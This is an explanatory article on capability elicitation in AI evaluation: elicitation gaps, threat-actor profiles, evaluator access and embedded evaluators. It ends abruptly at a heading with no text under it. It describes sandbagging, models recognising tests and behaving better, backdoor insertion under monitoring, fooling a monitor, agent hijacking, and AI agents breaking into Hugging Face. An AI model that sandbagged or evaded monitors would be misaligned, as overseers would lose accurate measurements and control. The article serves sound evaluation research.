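# Capability elicitation: measuring what an AI model can do when it is tested properly

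## Why a test score usually understates what a model can do

Capability elicitation means trying to get the best performance an artificial intelligence (AI) model can give on a task. Companies, governments and academics test AI models to compare products, or to find out whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon. The same model may score far higher if the test words the question better, provides better tools, or allows more time or money. *The Elicitation Game*, a machine-learning conference paper, notes many cases in which people brought out hidden abilities in a model, sometimes long after its release. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, cites research estimating that the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase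 in the computing power used for training.

### What goes into a test

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous library of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. To write text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick usually involves chance, so the model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

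The prompt is the text that the model starts from, which includes the question and any instructions, examples or documents the tester adds. A model only produces text, and other software has to act on that text before anything happens in the world. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to run some code or search the web, and a program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The software that manages this exchange is the scaffold (called the harness in some sources). It gives the model its context, runs its tool calls and controls when the model stops. Fine-tuning, unlike prompts, tools and scaffolds, changes the model's weights. It is further training of a finished model, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used.

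Testers can adjust all of these. The AI Security Institute lists techniques such as prompting the model to split a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and using software that collects several answers and keeps the best. Some testers also have several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

A protocol is the set of such choices for one test: the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, any fine-tuning, the number of attempts, and the inference budget, meaning the tokens, time or money that the model may use on each task. It excludes the tasks and the marking rules, since otherwise a tester could raise the score just by marking more leniently. Once the tasks and marking are fixed, the score depends on both the model and the protocol, so a report that a model scored 40% is incomplete unless it also describes the protocol.

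Published research often leaves out the elicitation set-up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and users can often switch this reasoning on or off, with large effects on the score. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclosed which setting the researchers had used. Yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim reported without its elicitation set-up is a claim about one test configuration. They did not rerun any of the experiments, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions would change under better conditions, but they argue that readers usually cannot tell either.

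### Capability as a maximum

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that the field has no rigorous conception of "capability". It describes researchers inferring a capability from success on tasks that supposedly require it, and notes that "the model can do this" may mean that an ability is either partly or robustly present. One of the formal definitions it considers would credit a model with addition if any circuit inside it could add, even if that circuit never became active. A tester who has only scores needs a more practical definition.

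Let S(m, p) be the expected score of model m under protocol p: the average that the tester would get by repeating the test many times, so that the luck of individual runs washes out. Let P be a stated set of feasible protocols, for example everything that a skilled team could try in a month for $10,000 without supplying the answers. The capability of the model over that set is its best expected score:

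C(m, P) = the maximum of S(m, p) over all protocols p in P

If the tester in fact used protocol p₀, the elicitation gap is the difference between that maximum and the measured score:

Gap = C(m, P) − S(m, p₀)

As long as p₀ belongs to P, the gap cannot be negative, because the score under p₀ cannot exceed the highest score under any protocol in P. The score from any valid protocol is therefore a lower bound on capability, however carefully the tester chose the protocol. It equals the capability only if no other protocol in P gives a higher score.

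An invented example may help. A model called Heron faces 100 short computer programs, each with one fault to repair, and a tester obtains these expected scores:

| Protocol | What Heron gets | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| A | The bare question and one attempt | 22 of 100 |
| B | An instruction to reason step by step, and a larger token budget | 37 of 100 |
| C | As B, with a scaffold that runs each repair, returns the error messages and allows ten tries | 61 of 100 |

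Suppose the tester publishes only the 22%. If P contains only A, Heron's capability is 22% and the gap is zero. If P contains A and B, the capability is 37% and the gap is 15 points. If P also contains C, the capability is 61% and the gap is 39 points. A year later, someone fine-tunes Heron on a few hundred other repaired programs and reaches 70%. Each earlier score was a correct measurement of Heron under one protocol, but it would be wrong to read any of them as Heron's limit.

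"Can Heron repair programs?" therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies the set of protocols. Adding protocols to the set can raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. If the set allows unlimited training, the maximum has little to do with Heron, since enough training could build the skill almost from nothing. Which protocols to allow is a matter of judgement. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts an ability as latent if prompting or steering (pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) brings it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This rule suits research on what a model has already learned. It is less useful to someone worried about theft, because a thief with the weights can fine-tune them, and the harm to victims is the same whether fine-tuning elicits a skill or teaches it.

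*The Master Key Hypothesis* also offers an alternative to the maximum. It defines a capability as present only if average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. If we extend that definition to Heron's three protocols, the average is 40%. With a threshold of 50%, Heron has the ability under the maximum definition but not under the average one. The average seems to be the better guide to what ordinary users will experience, but it is the wrong measure for a safety test because an attacker will use whichever prompt works rather than one drawn at random.

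The maximum has its own weakness, because testers observe only noisy estimates of expected scores. *The Capability Frontier* warns that a single run underestimates what models can achieve, while taking the highest of several noisy runs overestimates it. If ten protocols all have a true success rate of 50% on every task, a separate run of 100 tasks under each will typically miss that rate by about five points in either direction. The best of the ten will on average score about 58%, with the extra eight points due entirely to luck. A tester can remove most of this bias by choosing the protocol on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

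Still, the larger error in practice is usually underestimation, because testers try so few protocols. A prompt of only 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ different forms. Small losses also compound, so a tester can get every setting nearly right and still end up with a score far below the best available one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine settings that each reduce a model's performance by 5%. If the losses multiply independently, 63% of the full performance is left, and with losses of 10% each, only 39%. They acknowledge that real settings interact and can compensate for one another, so these figures don't estimate a typical gap.

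### Successes and failures as evidence

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test conclusively shows a model can find a class of security flaw if the model finds it, but shows much less if the model doesn't. One working protocol in P is enough to prove that some protocol works, whereas proving that none does means ruling out every protocol in P, including those nobody has tried.

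A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model's successes are genuine. The model may have memorised the answers from its training text or cheated the marking. It may also have guessed well, which is why *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's ability only when the probability of success on it reaches a set threshold.

Even a genuine success shows only that a model can do tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set. The score is weaker evidence of how the model would do on real computer networks, which differ from test questions. A score can therefore understate what a model could do on the test while overstating how useful it would be at work.

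A model can fail a test item for many reasons besides lack of ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists an unlucky run, ambiguous wording and marking software that misreads the answer, and concludes that a single failed item is not enough to diagnose the cause. The model may also have refused the request or run out of budget halfway through, or a tool may have crashed. The model may even have underperformed deliberately, which is called sandbagging.

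Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. They are right that a failed test doesn't prove a model lacks an ability, but it is still evidence, and its strength depends almost entirely on how good the elicitation was. As an invented example, suppose a tester initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some dangerous ability, and that a model without the ability never passes the test. The tester can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out what a failure shows. If the test would expose the ability only 30% of the time when it is there, a failure lowers the probability of the ability from 50% to about 41%. If the test would expose it 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 5%.

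Barnett and Thiergart point out that there are no principled methods for telling whether a tester has elicited a model's abilities as well as possible. Testers have to argue for a figure like 95% from indirect signs, and someone with a new scaffold may overturn the argument a month later.

### Who needs to worry about the gap

A company choosing between two products can often tolerate a gap between a model's test score and the highest score anyone could reach, because it wants to know how each model will perform with its own tools and budget. The gap can hurt the company when it differs between the products. Suppose a rival to Heron repairs 30 programs under protocol A and 45 under protocol C. A buyer who plans to paste questions into a chat window should take the rival, while one who will build the scaffold should take Heron. The second buyer would choose wrongly from a ranking of bare-question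 scores. That mistake is expensive, but the buyer will probably notice it and can switch.

For someone who must rule out a danger, an undetected gap is much more serious. Suppose fault repair were a dangerous skill and real harm became possible once a model could repair 50 programs out of 100. Heron's published score of 22% would make it look safe, even though anyone able to build protocol C could already get it above that threshold. The tester may not discover the error until the harm occurs. An overestimate can also lead to needless delay or restrictions on a harmless product, but these are usually easier to reverse.

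Where the worry is misuse by people, only the protocols that those people could carry out matter. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess this risk if they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of that standard. Evaluators can gain an advantage by working with versions of the model that have had no safety training, or by fine-tuning for the dangerous skill, but they lose it if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart are more troubled by the possibility of an AI system that acts on its own, towards ends its developers never intended. Such a system might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, so evaluators could no longer rely on the limits of what people can do with a model.

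## Deciding whose effort the test must match

A tester measuring capability over a set of feasible protocols must first decide who the protocols have to be feasible for. An ordinary user types questions into a chat window. A skilled criminal group can build its own scaffold and pay for thousands of attempts, and a state can assign a large staff to the problem for a year. A thief who has copied the weights can fine-tune them. If the developer publishes the weights, the programmers and researchers of the open-source community can also fine-tune them and share the improved models, which much less skilled people can then download. If the worry is that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, the test has to match the effort the model itself could make.

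The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the relevant field, and their access to computing power. The tasks that belong in the test also depend on which malicious user it assumes. For example, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) considers software developers who attack a company from inside its network. They already know something about the target, so the model's skill at scouting it from outside is not critical.

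Developers are often vague about whose effort a test must match. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Magic, which makes coding models, described a talented attacker at the level of a computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Under Microsoft's policy, testers should extrapolate their elicitation resources to those available to the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the policy 75% on this criterion but calls for more detail about those resources. Without that detail, nobody can say whether five attempts at each task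 are enough or a hundred are needed.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do in deployment if something in its real inputs "unlocks" dangerous behaviour that the tests did not bring out. The techniques are much the same, but the tester stands in for people using the model in the first case and for the model's real inputs in the second.

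An upper limit may seem to conflict with the earlier point that a test score is only a lower bound on capability. The two are compatible if the limit applies to particular people. Let A be the set of protocols that the feared actor could carry out, and t the tester's own best protocol. If

S(m, t) ≥ S(m, p) for every protocol p in A,

then the tester's score is an upper limit on what that actor can expect from the model, even if someone else could do better still. Nobody can list everything in A, so the tester has to argue for the inequality from evidence about who has more skill, money and time.

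Redwood Research breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. It illustrates them with an experiment on models that write software and might plant backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program.

1. Specify a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors the model inserts over a whole deployment.
2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. The researchers wrote programming problems in which a model tries to insert a backdoor despite monitoring.
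3. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy. A red team (people who play the attacker) prompted the models to carry out promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy to the risk metric. The researchers used statistics and game theory to make a conservative estimate of the number of backdoors in a real deployment.

Good work at the third step can't make up for a bad choice at the second. If the proxy is harder than the real task, a model may fail the proxy and still be dangerous. An easier but necessary part of the real task is a safer proxy, because a model that can't do that part can't do the whole task.

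In the third step, the developer replaces the people or model it distrusts with a bounding adversary, Redwood Research's term for a substitute that must be at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces. With people, this mostly means comparing labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists likely to use the model.

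The comparison is harder when the test must represent what the model itself might do. The developer then needs a stand-in that behaves as badly as the real model plausibly could, for example as it would behave in deployment if it had been sandbagging during the test. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task may produce one, provided the training removes whatever was holding the model back. More contractors may not help if, as Barnett and Thiergart feared, the model has abilities that no human has managed to elicit. Redwood Research imagines a model that recognises the owner of an anonymous Twitter account from the writing and uses this kind of knowledge to convince a monitoring system that it is not in a test.

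The two purposes can also require different tools. If a company plans to give a model access to its own servers, a test of what the model might do there should include that access, even though no outside criminal would have it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use.

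### Why testers improve the model first

ARC Evals, an evaluation organisation now called METR, gives three reasons to improve a model before testing it, even though testing it exactly as the developer ships it would be simpler. First, someone may modify the model after the test because the developer publishes the weights, a thief takes them or an employee has access to them. Second, even if the weights are secure, many users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and it is hard to put a limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect the developer of adjusting the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder to do.

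ARC Evals aims to measure the ability someone could reach with "plausible" amounts of improvement. Its guidelines are meant to estimate this without requiring the tester to do all of that work in advance. ARC Evals had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

Sources differ somewhat on how much improvement testers should attempt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends attempting about as much as a motivated bad actor would. It says that doing more is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, though it calls the right amount an open question. Redwood Research's bounding adversary must be at least as capable as the real one. A tester who aims for an exact match will fall short if the actor turns out to be stronger than expected. How much that matters depends on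 whether the developer can correct the mistake.

### Hosted models and released weights

People keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods, so a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Redwood Research restricts its analysis to stationary deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones by testing the model under present conditions and again when methods improve. If the new result is worrying, the developer can tighten its filters, withdraw access or shut the model down.

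None of these responses works on weights that people have already downloaded. As Zhang emphasises, the developer can't recall the copies, update their safeguards or see how anyone uses them. A claim about released weights must hold as long as anyone keeps a copy, whereas a claim about a hosted model need only hold until the next test. The developer must therefore allow from the start for fine-tuning and for methods that nobody has yet invented.

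Theft can turn a hosted model into a released one without the developer's consent. To judge who could manage it, testers can use a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce its five classes of operation:

| Operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempt | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
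| Professional opportunist | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Cybercrime syndicate | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Standard operation by a leading state | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The third class also includes disgruntled employees, who have far less money but much better access. RAND acknowledges that placing attackers on a single scale is a simplification, because they differ in several ways. The budgets cover only the break-in, so they are at best a rough guide to what a thief could spend on the model afterwards.

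The people who could steal a model may not be the ones who would gain most from misusing it. In a policy that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind argues that the actors likely to gain most help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a serious threat of syndicate-level theft. That would justify leaving fine-tuning out of a test of what these actors could do with the model, unless a more capable thief passes the weights on to them.

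One objection to this approach is that no red team can match the combined efforts of the machine-learning research community. Redwood Research accepts this but replies that developers can forecast improvements, monitor them and repeat the test as they arrive. The red team can also read the same published research that a lone terrorist can, so it can stay ahead of him even as the research community overtakes it.

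The reply works reasonably well for hosted models, although it misses methods that a state or criminal group keeps secret. The safety margin also has to cover the delay before the developer responds. If new methods add two points a month to a model's score, and the developer tests every three months and needs another month to respond, the score can rise eight points before anything changes. With released weights, the developer has to rely on the forecast, because monitoring can reveal that a model has become dangerous but can't reverse it.

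### From a profile to a specification

Zhang proposes describing an actor by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One of his examples is a group of five criminals seeking quick profit, with commercial attack tools, rented infrastructure, between $50,000 and $1 million, and at most a week. They understand basic hacking concepts but know little about any particular target. The profile is still ambiguous about their skill with AI. Its code places them among people who build software around models, but its description calls their fluency "intermediate", which is the label for the tier below. A cautious tester would assume the higher tier.

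Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented program-repair model, sells access to it but keeps the weights private. The developer wants to claim that such a group could not use Heron to break into a medium-sized company. The figures below are also invented.

| | The group | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Can build scaffolds; knows basic hacking | Testers at least as good at scaffolds, with hints for steps the group could do unaided |
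| Money | $50,000 for use of the model | $50 per run, for up to 1,000 runs |
| Attempts | Ten runs at each of 100 companies | Ten runs per simulated company, or one where failure would lock the attacker out |
| Tools | Commercial attack software, rented servers | The same or better, listed in the results |
| Fine-tuning | Not available | Not used |
| Working time | One week | One week, plus time to learn the test set-up |
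| Period of the claim | New methods may appear at any time | Three months, or less if a much better method appears |

The hints are based on a suggestion by Zhang. Without them, Heron might fail at a step that the criminals could do themselves, and the test would record a failure that would not have stopped the attack. Zhang also recommends giving testers extra time at the start, because they may do worse than real attackers while they are still learning the set-up.

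*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that limit an attacker's attempts from those that don't. An attacker can analyse a program on their own computer as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. An attacker with only one chance will prepare more, for instance by practising on a copy of the target.

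Preparation and retries can be cheap. Wei and colleagues improved an agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting point, with a budget of eight hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. Eight hours would cost $24 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The researchers allowed no help from outside information or a stronger model, so real criminals might do better. But the researchers' methods included training the model on its own successes, which Heron's customers could not do.

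The wording of the claim also matters, because Heron could be unlikely to help against any given company while the group still expects to profit. If the group has a 1% chance of breaking into each of the hundred companies, and the chances are independent, it has a 63% chance of breaking into at least one.

Different actors may require different test tasks as well as different budgets. Zhang's other example is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory, several months to spare and less than $1,000. This person already has much of the relevant knowledge, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps participants with doctoral-level expertise, rather than undergraduates, with planning.

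Such profiles rest on little evidence. Zhang based his money tiers partly on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Those plotters had no AI models to help them, and he notes that AI may shorten the time an attack takes. A tester should therefore check whether the conclusion still holds for a somewhat richer or more patient actor.

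If Heron's developer decided to publish the weights, the specification would have to change, even for the same group of criminals. The group could download a version that somebody else had fine-tuned for hacking, so the testers would need to fine-tune Heron too. They would also have to drop the three-month limit, because the developer could no longer withdraw the model from the group after a later test.

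## What access an evaluator needs

The test planned for Heron assumes that the testers can run the model however they like. A developer's own staff usually can, but outside evaluators depend on what the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper reports that outsiders often get little of each, which makes false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability the model has, more likely.

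Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and some ability to retrain it, and white-box access gives full access to those workings. Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They found black-box methods unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) and hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

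### From the public product to the weights

An evaluator who tests the public product faces the same filters, refusals and usage limits as any customer. The filters and refusals can hide what the model can do, and the usage limits may keep the number of runs too small for a reliable result. If the true success rate is 50%, reducing the typical error from five percentage points to one takes 2,500 runs instead of 100. The product has also already been released by this stage, so any danger the evaluator finds is one the public is already exposed to.

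An application programming interface (API) lets the evaluator's own software send the model thousands of questions, with prompts and tools the evaluator chooses. Some APIs also let the evaluator control sampling (how each token is chosen) and see the probability the model assigned to each token, usually as a logarithm (a "log-probability"). Evaluators can use these probabilities to detect abilities that a small sample would probably miss. Suppose the correct answer to a dangerous question is ten tokens long, and Heron gives each correct token a probability of one half when all the earlier tokens are correct. Heron will produce the whole answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so an evaluator who samples 100 answers has a 91% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can feed in the correct answer and read the probability of each token can calculate the rate from a single run. This works only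 for answers whose wording is known in advance, so it helps little with long tasks such as breaking into a network.

Developers often hide the full text of a model's reasoning from customers. Charnock and colleagues say that seeing it can help an evaluator tell whether a model was unable to do a task, refused, or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), since the final answer may look the same in each case. But the written reasoning does not always accurately show how the model reached its answer, so a transcript with no sign of sandbagging doesn't rule it out.

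Developers also use classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. If evaluators can't switch the classifiers off, they test the model and classifiers together and learn little about what an attacker who bypassed the classifiers could get from the model. In 2025 OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute versions of its models with some protections lifted, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institute's work on safeguards against biological misuse led to more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

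Even with the classifiers off, the model may refuse because it was trained to. A helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, avoids most of these refusals. Without one, the evaluator has to get around the refusals or risk counting them as inability. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models as black-box access and log-probabilities as grey-box. But for dangerous capabilities, the helpful-only model may well be more useful, because the log-probabilities of a model that refuses mostly show how likely it is to refuse.

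Fine-tuning lets the evaluator train the model on the dangerous task itself. Charnock and colleagues say this gives a more reliable upper estimate of capability. An evaluator who can't fine-tune the model has little basis for saying what a thief could do with a stolen copy of it.

White-box access gives an evaluator the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would affect a result). The evaluator can then steer the model's internal activity or design a new training objective, rather than only supply new examples. Charnock and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, cite work in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that testers missed when they saw only inputs and outputs. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this access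 because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them.

The developer can run all of these operations on its own servers, so evaluators don't need a copy of the weights. However, a copy would let them repeat the test after the developer replaces the model. Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same version important for checking results.

### Time, computing power and information

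The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025 outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after its first year, reports that its automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and give low confidence that they have found the model's best performance. Elicitation tailored to the model takes one to two weeks, and full testing by outside experts can take several. Even with all its methods, the institute thought it was far from being able to claim that it had measured the most a well-motivated actor could achieve.

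A few more days of access can reverse an evaluator's finding. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two security flaws that it at first thought were useless to attackers. As OpenAI recounts in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. This tested a product's security rather than a model's capability, but a team that had to leave after its first analysis would have reported the flaws as harmless.

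Longer tests can delay the developer's release. If the developer keeps training the model during testing, the version that outsiders test may differ from the one it sells.

Someone also has to pay for the runs. At the $50 per run allowed for Heron, 100 runs cost $5,000 and 2,500 cost $125,000. Developers can help by providing free credits. METR, formerly ARC Evals, says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens.

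The developer's own scaffold and test results give evaluators something to compare their own work with. If Heron's developer repaired 61 programs out of 100 and the outside evaluators managed only 40 on the same tasks, the evaluators know that their elicitation fell short. Developers sometimes offer much less. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, and METR had to take that statement on trust. The developer's staff can fill in what its documents leave out. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

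Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, which they believe match the standards of access in the European code:

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | The developer's standing instructions to the model, its tools, brief statements about internal tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
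| AL2 | Grey-box | Test methods, sample sizes, sampling settings | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Design of the scaffold, full internal test reports and transcripts | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

The scheme is somewhat circular, because a developer must judge how capable a model is before deciding how thoroughly outsiders may test it. The AI Security Institute starts with quick tests and moves to more intensive ones if the results are worrying or surprising. That only works if the quick tests catch the danger, and the institute says whether they do is an open question.

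### The risks of wider access

Developers have reasons to refuse access. Evaluators can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and with white-box access they might recover some of the weights. If their notes on bypassing the safeguards leaked, they would help an attacker. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Supervising visiting evaluators also takes staff time.

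Charnock and colleagues think that precautions common in other industries can deal with most of the problems that evaluator access creates for a developer. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, limit evaluators to the information their work requires, log what they do and close their accounts automatically when the test ends. Personnel checks, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements protect documents, and a single liaison officer reduces the load on other staff. These proposals are sensible, but some could weaken the evaluation. For instance, a strict confidentiality agreement may prevent an evaluator from publishing the evidence for an unwelcome finding.

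Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to protect their held-out test sets, which are questions the developer has not seen. If the evaluator runs those questions on the developer's servers, the developer could read them and train later models on the answers. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can run the test without showing either side the other's data. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

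### What the limits did to published findings

Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Apollo found low rates of deception but worried that the model might have recognised the tests. The low rates were therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts could help evaluators tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

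In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic's argument relied on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it from the report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed. METR was assessing Anthropic's argument, and would have needed to run its own tests to measure the models' abilities.

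METR had wider access for a report published the same month. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see the models' reasoning. The companies had no editorial control, but they could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, so readers may have had to accept some findings without seeing all the evidence for them.

### Evaluators inside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators work inside the company, follow models through training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what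 these evaluators may see or how they should report it.

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, responded later that month with *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asks how to ensure that the results are useful. The distinction in its title is sound, because better access gives an evaluator more protocols to try, but the measured score rises only if the evaluator has the time and skill to try them. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of them said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

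Anthropic has since partly kept its promise. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Accenture, whose specialist AI business will test models and their safeguards, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an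 open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but says they fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce, another research group, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessors can ask to speak to other employees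 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

These projects mostly concern whether OpenAI's models would misbehave and whether the company would notice. METR may run elicitation experiments to find misaligned behaviour, but not to measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack. To measure that, evaluators still depend largely on separate tests under separately negotiated terms.

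An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has a reason not to displease the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, cannot deal with this pressure. METR can publish what it finds under the present arrangement without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic still chooses whom to invite next time.

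## Removing false failures, including refusals

After testing Heron, the evaluators have a score and a transcript of every run. The transcript records the instructions, the model's text, its tool calls and what the tools returned. All failed runs count the same in the score, whether Heron misunderstood the network it was attacking, refused to start, or never received the full instructions because of a bug in the scaffold. Someone has to read the transcripts to tell these causes apart.

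In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, where a model acts as an airline's customer-service agent. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed and tasks on which the more capable models did relatively badly. They then had language models review the transcripts and checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty because the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, the instructions were ambiguous, or the database or marking contained an error. On average, the models succeeded in all five of their runs on 20.8% of all tasks, but on 40.0% of the sound ones. The search started from failures, so it was better suited to finding tasks that were unfairly hard than unfairly easy.

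### METR's three classes

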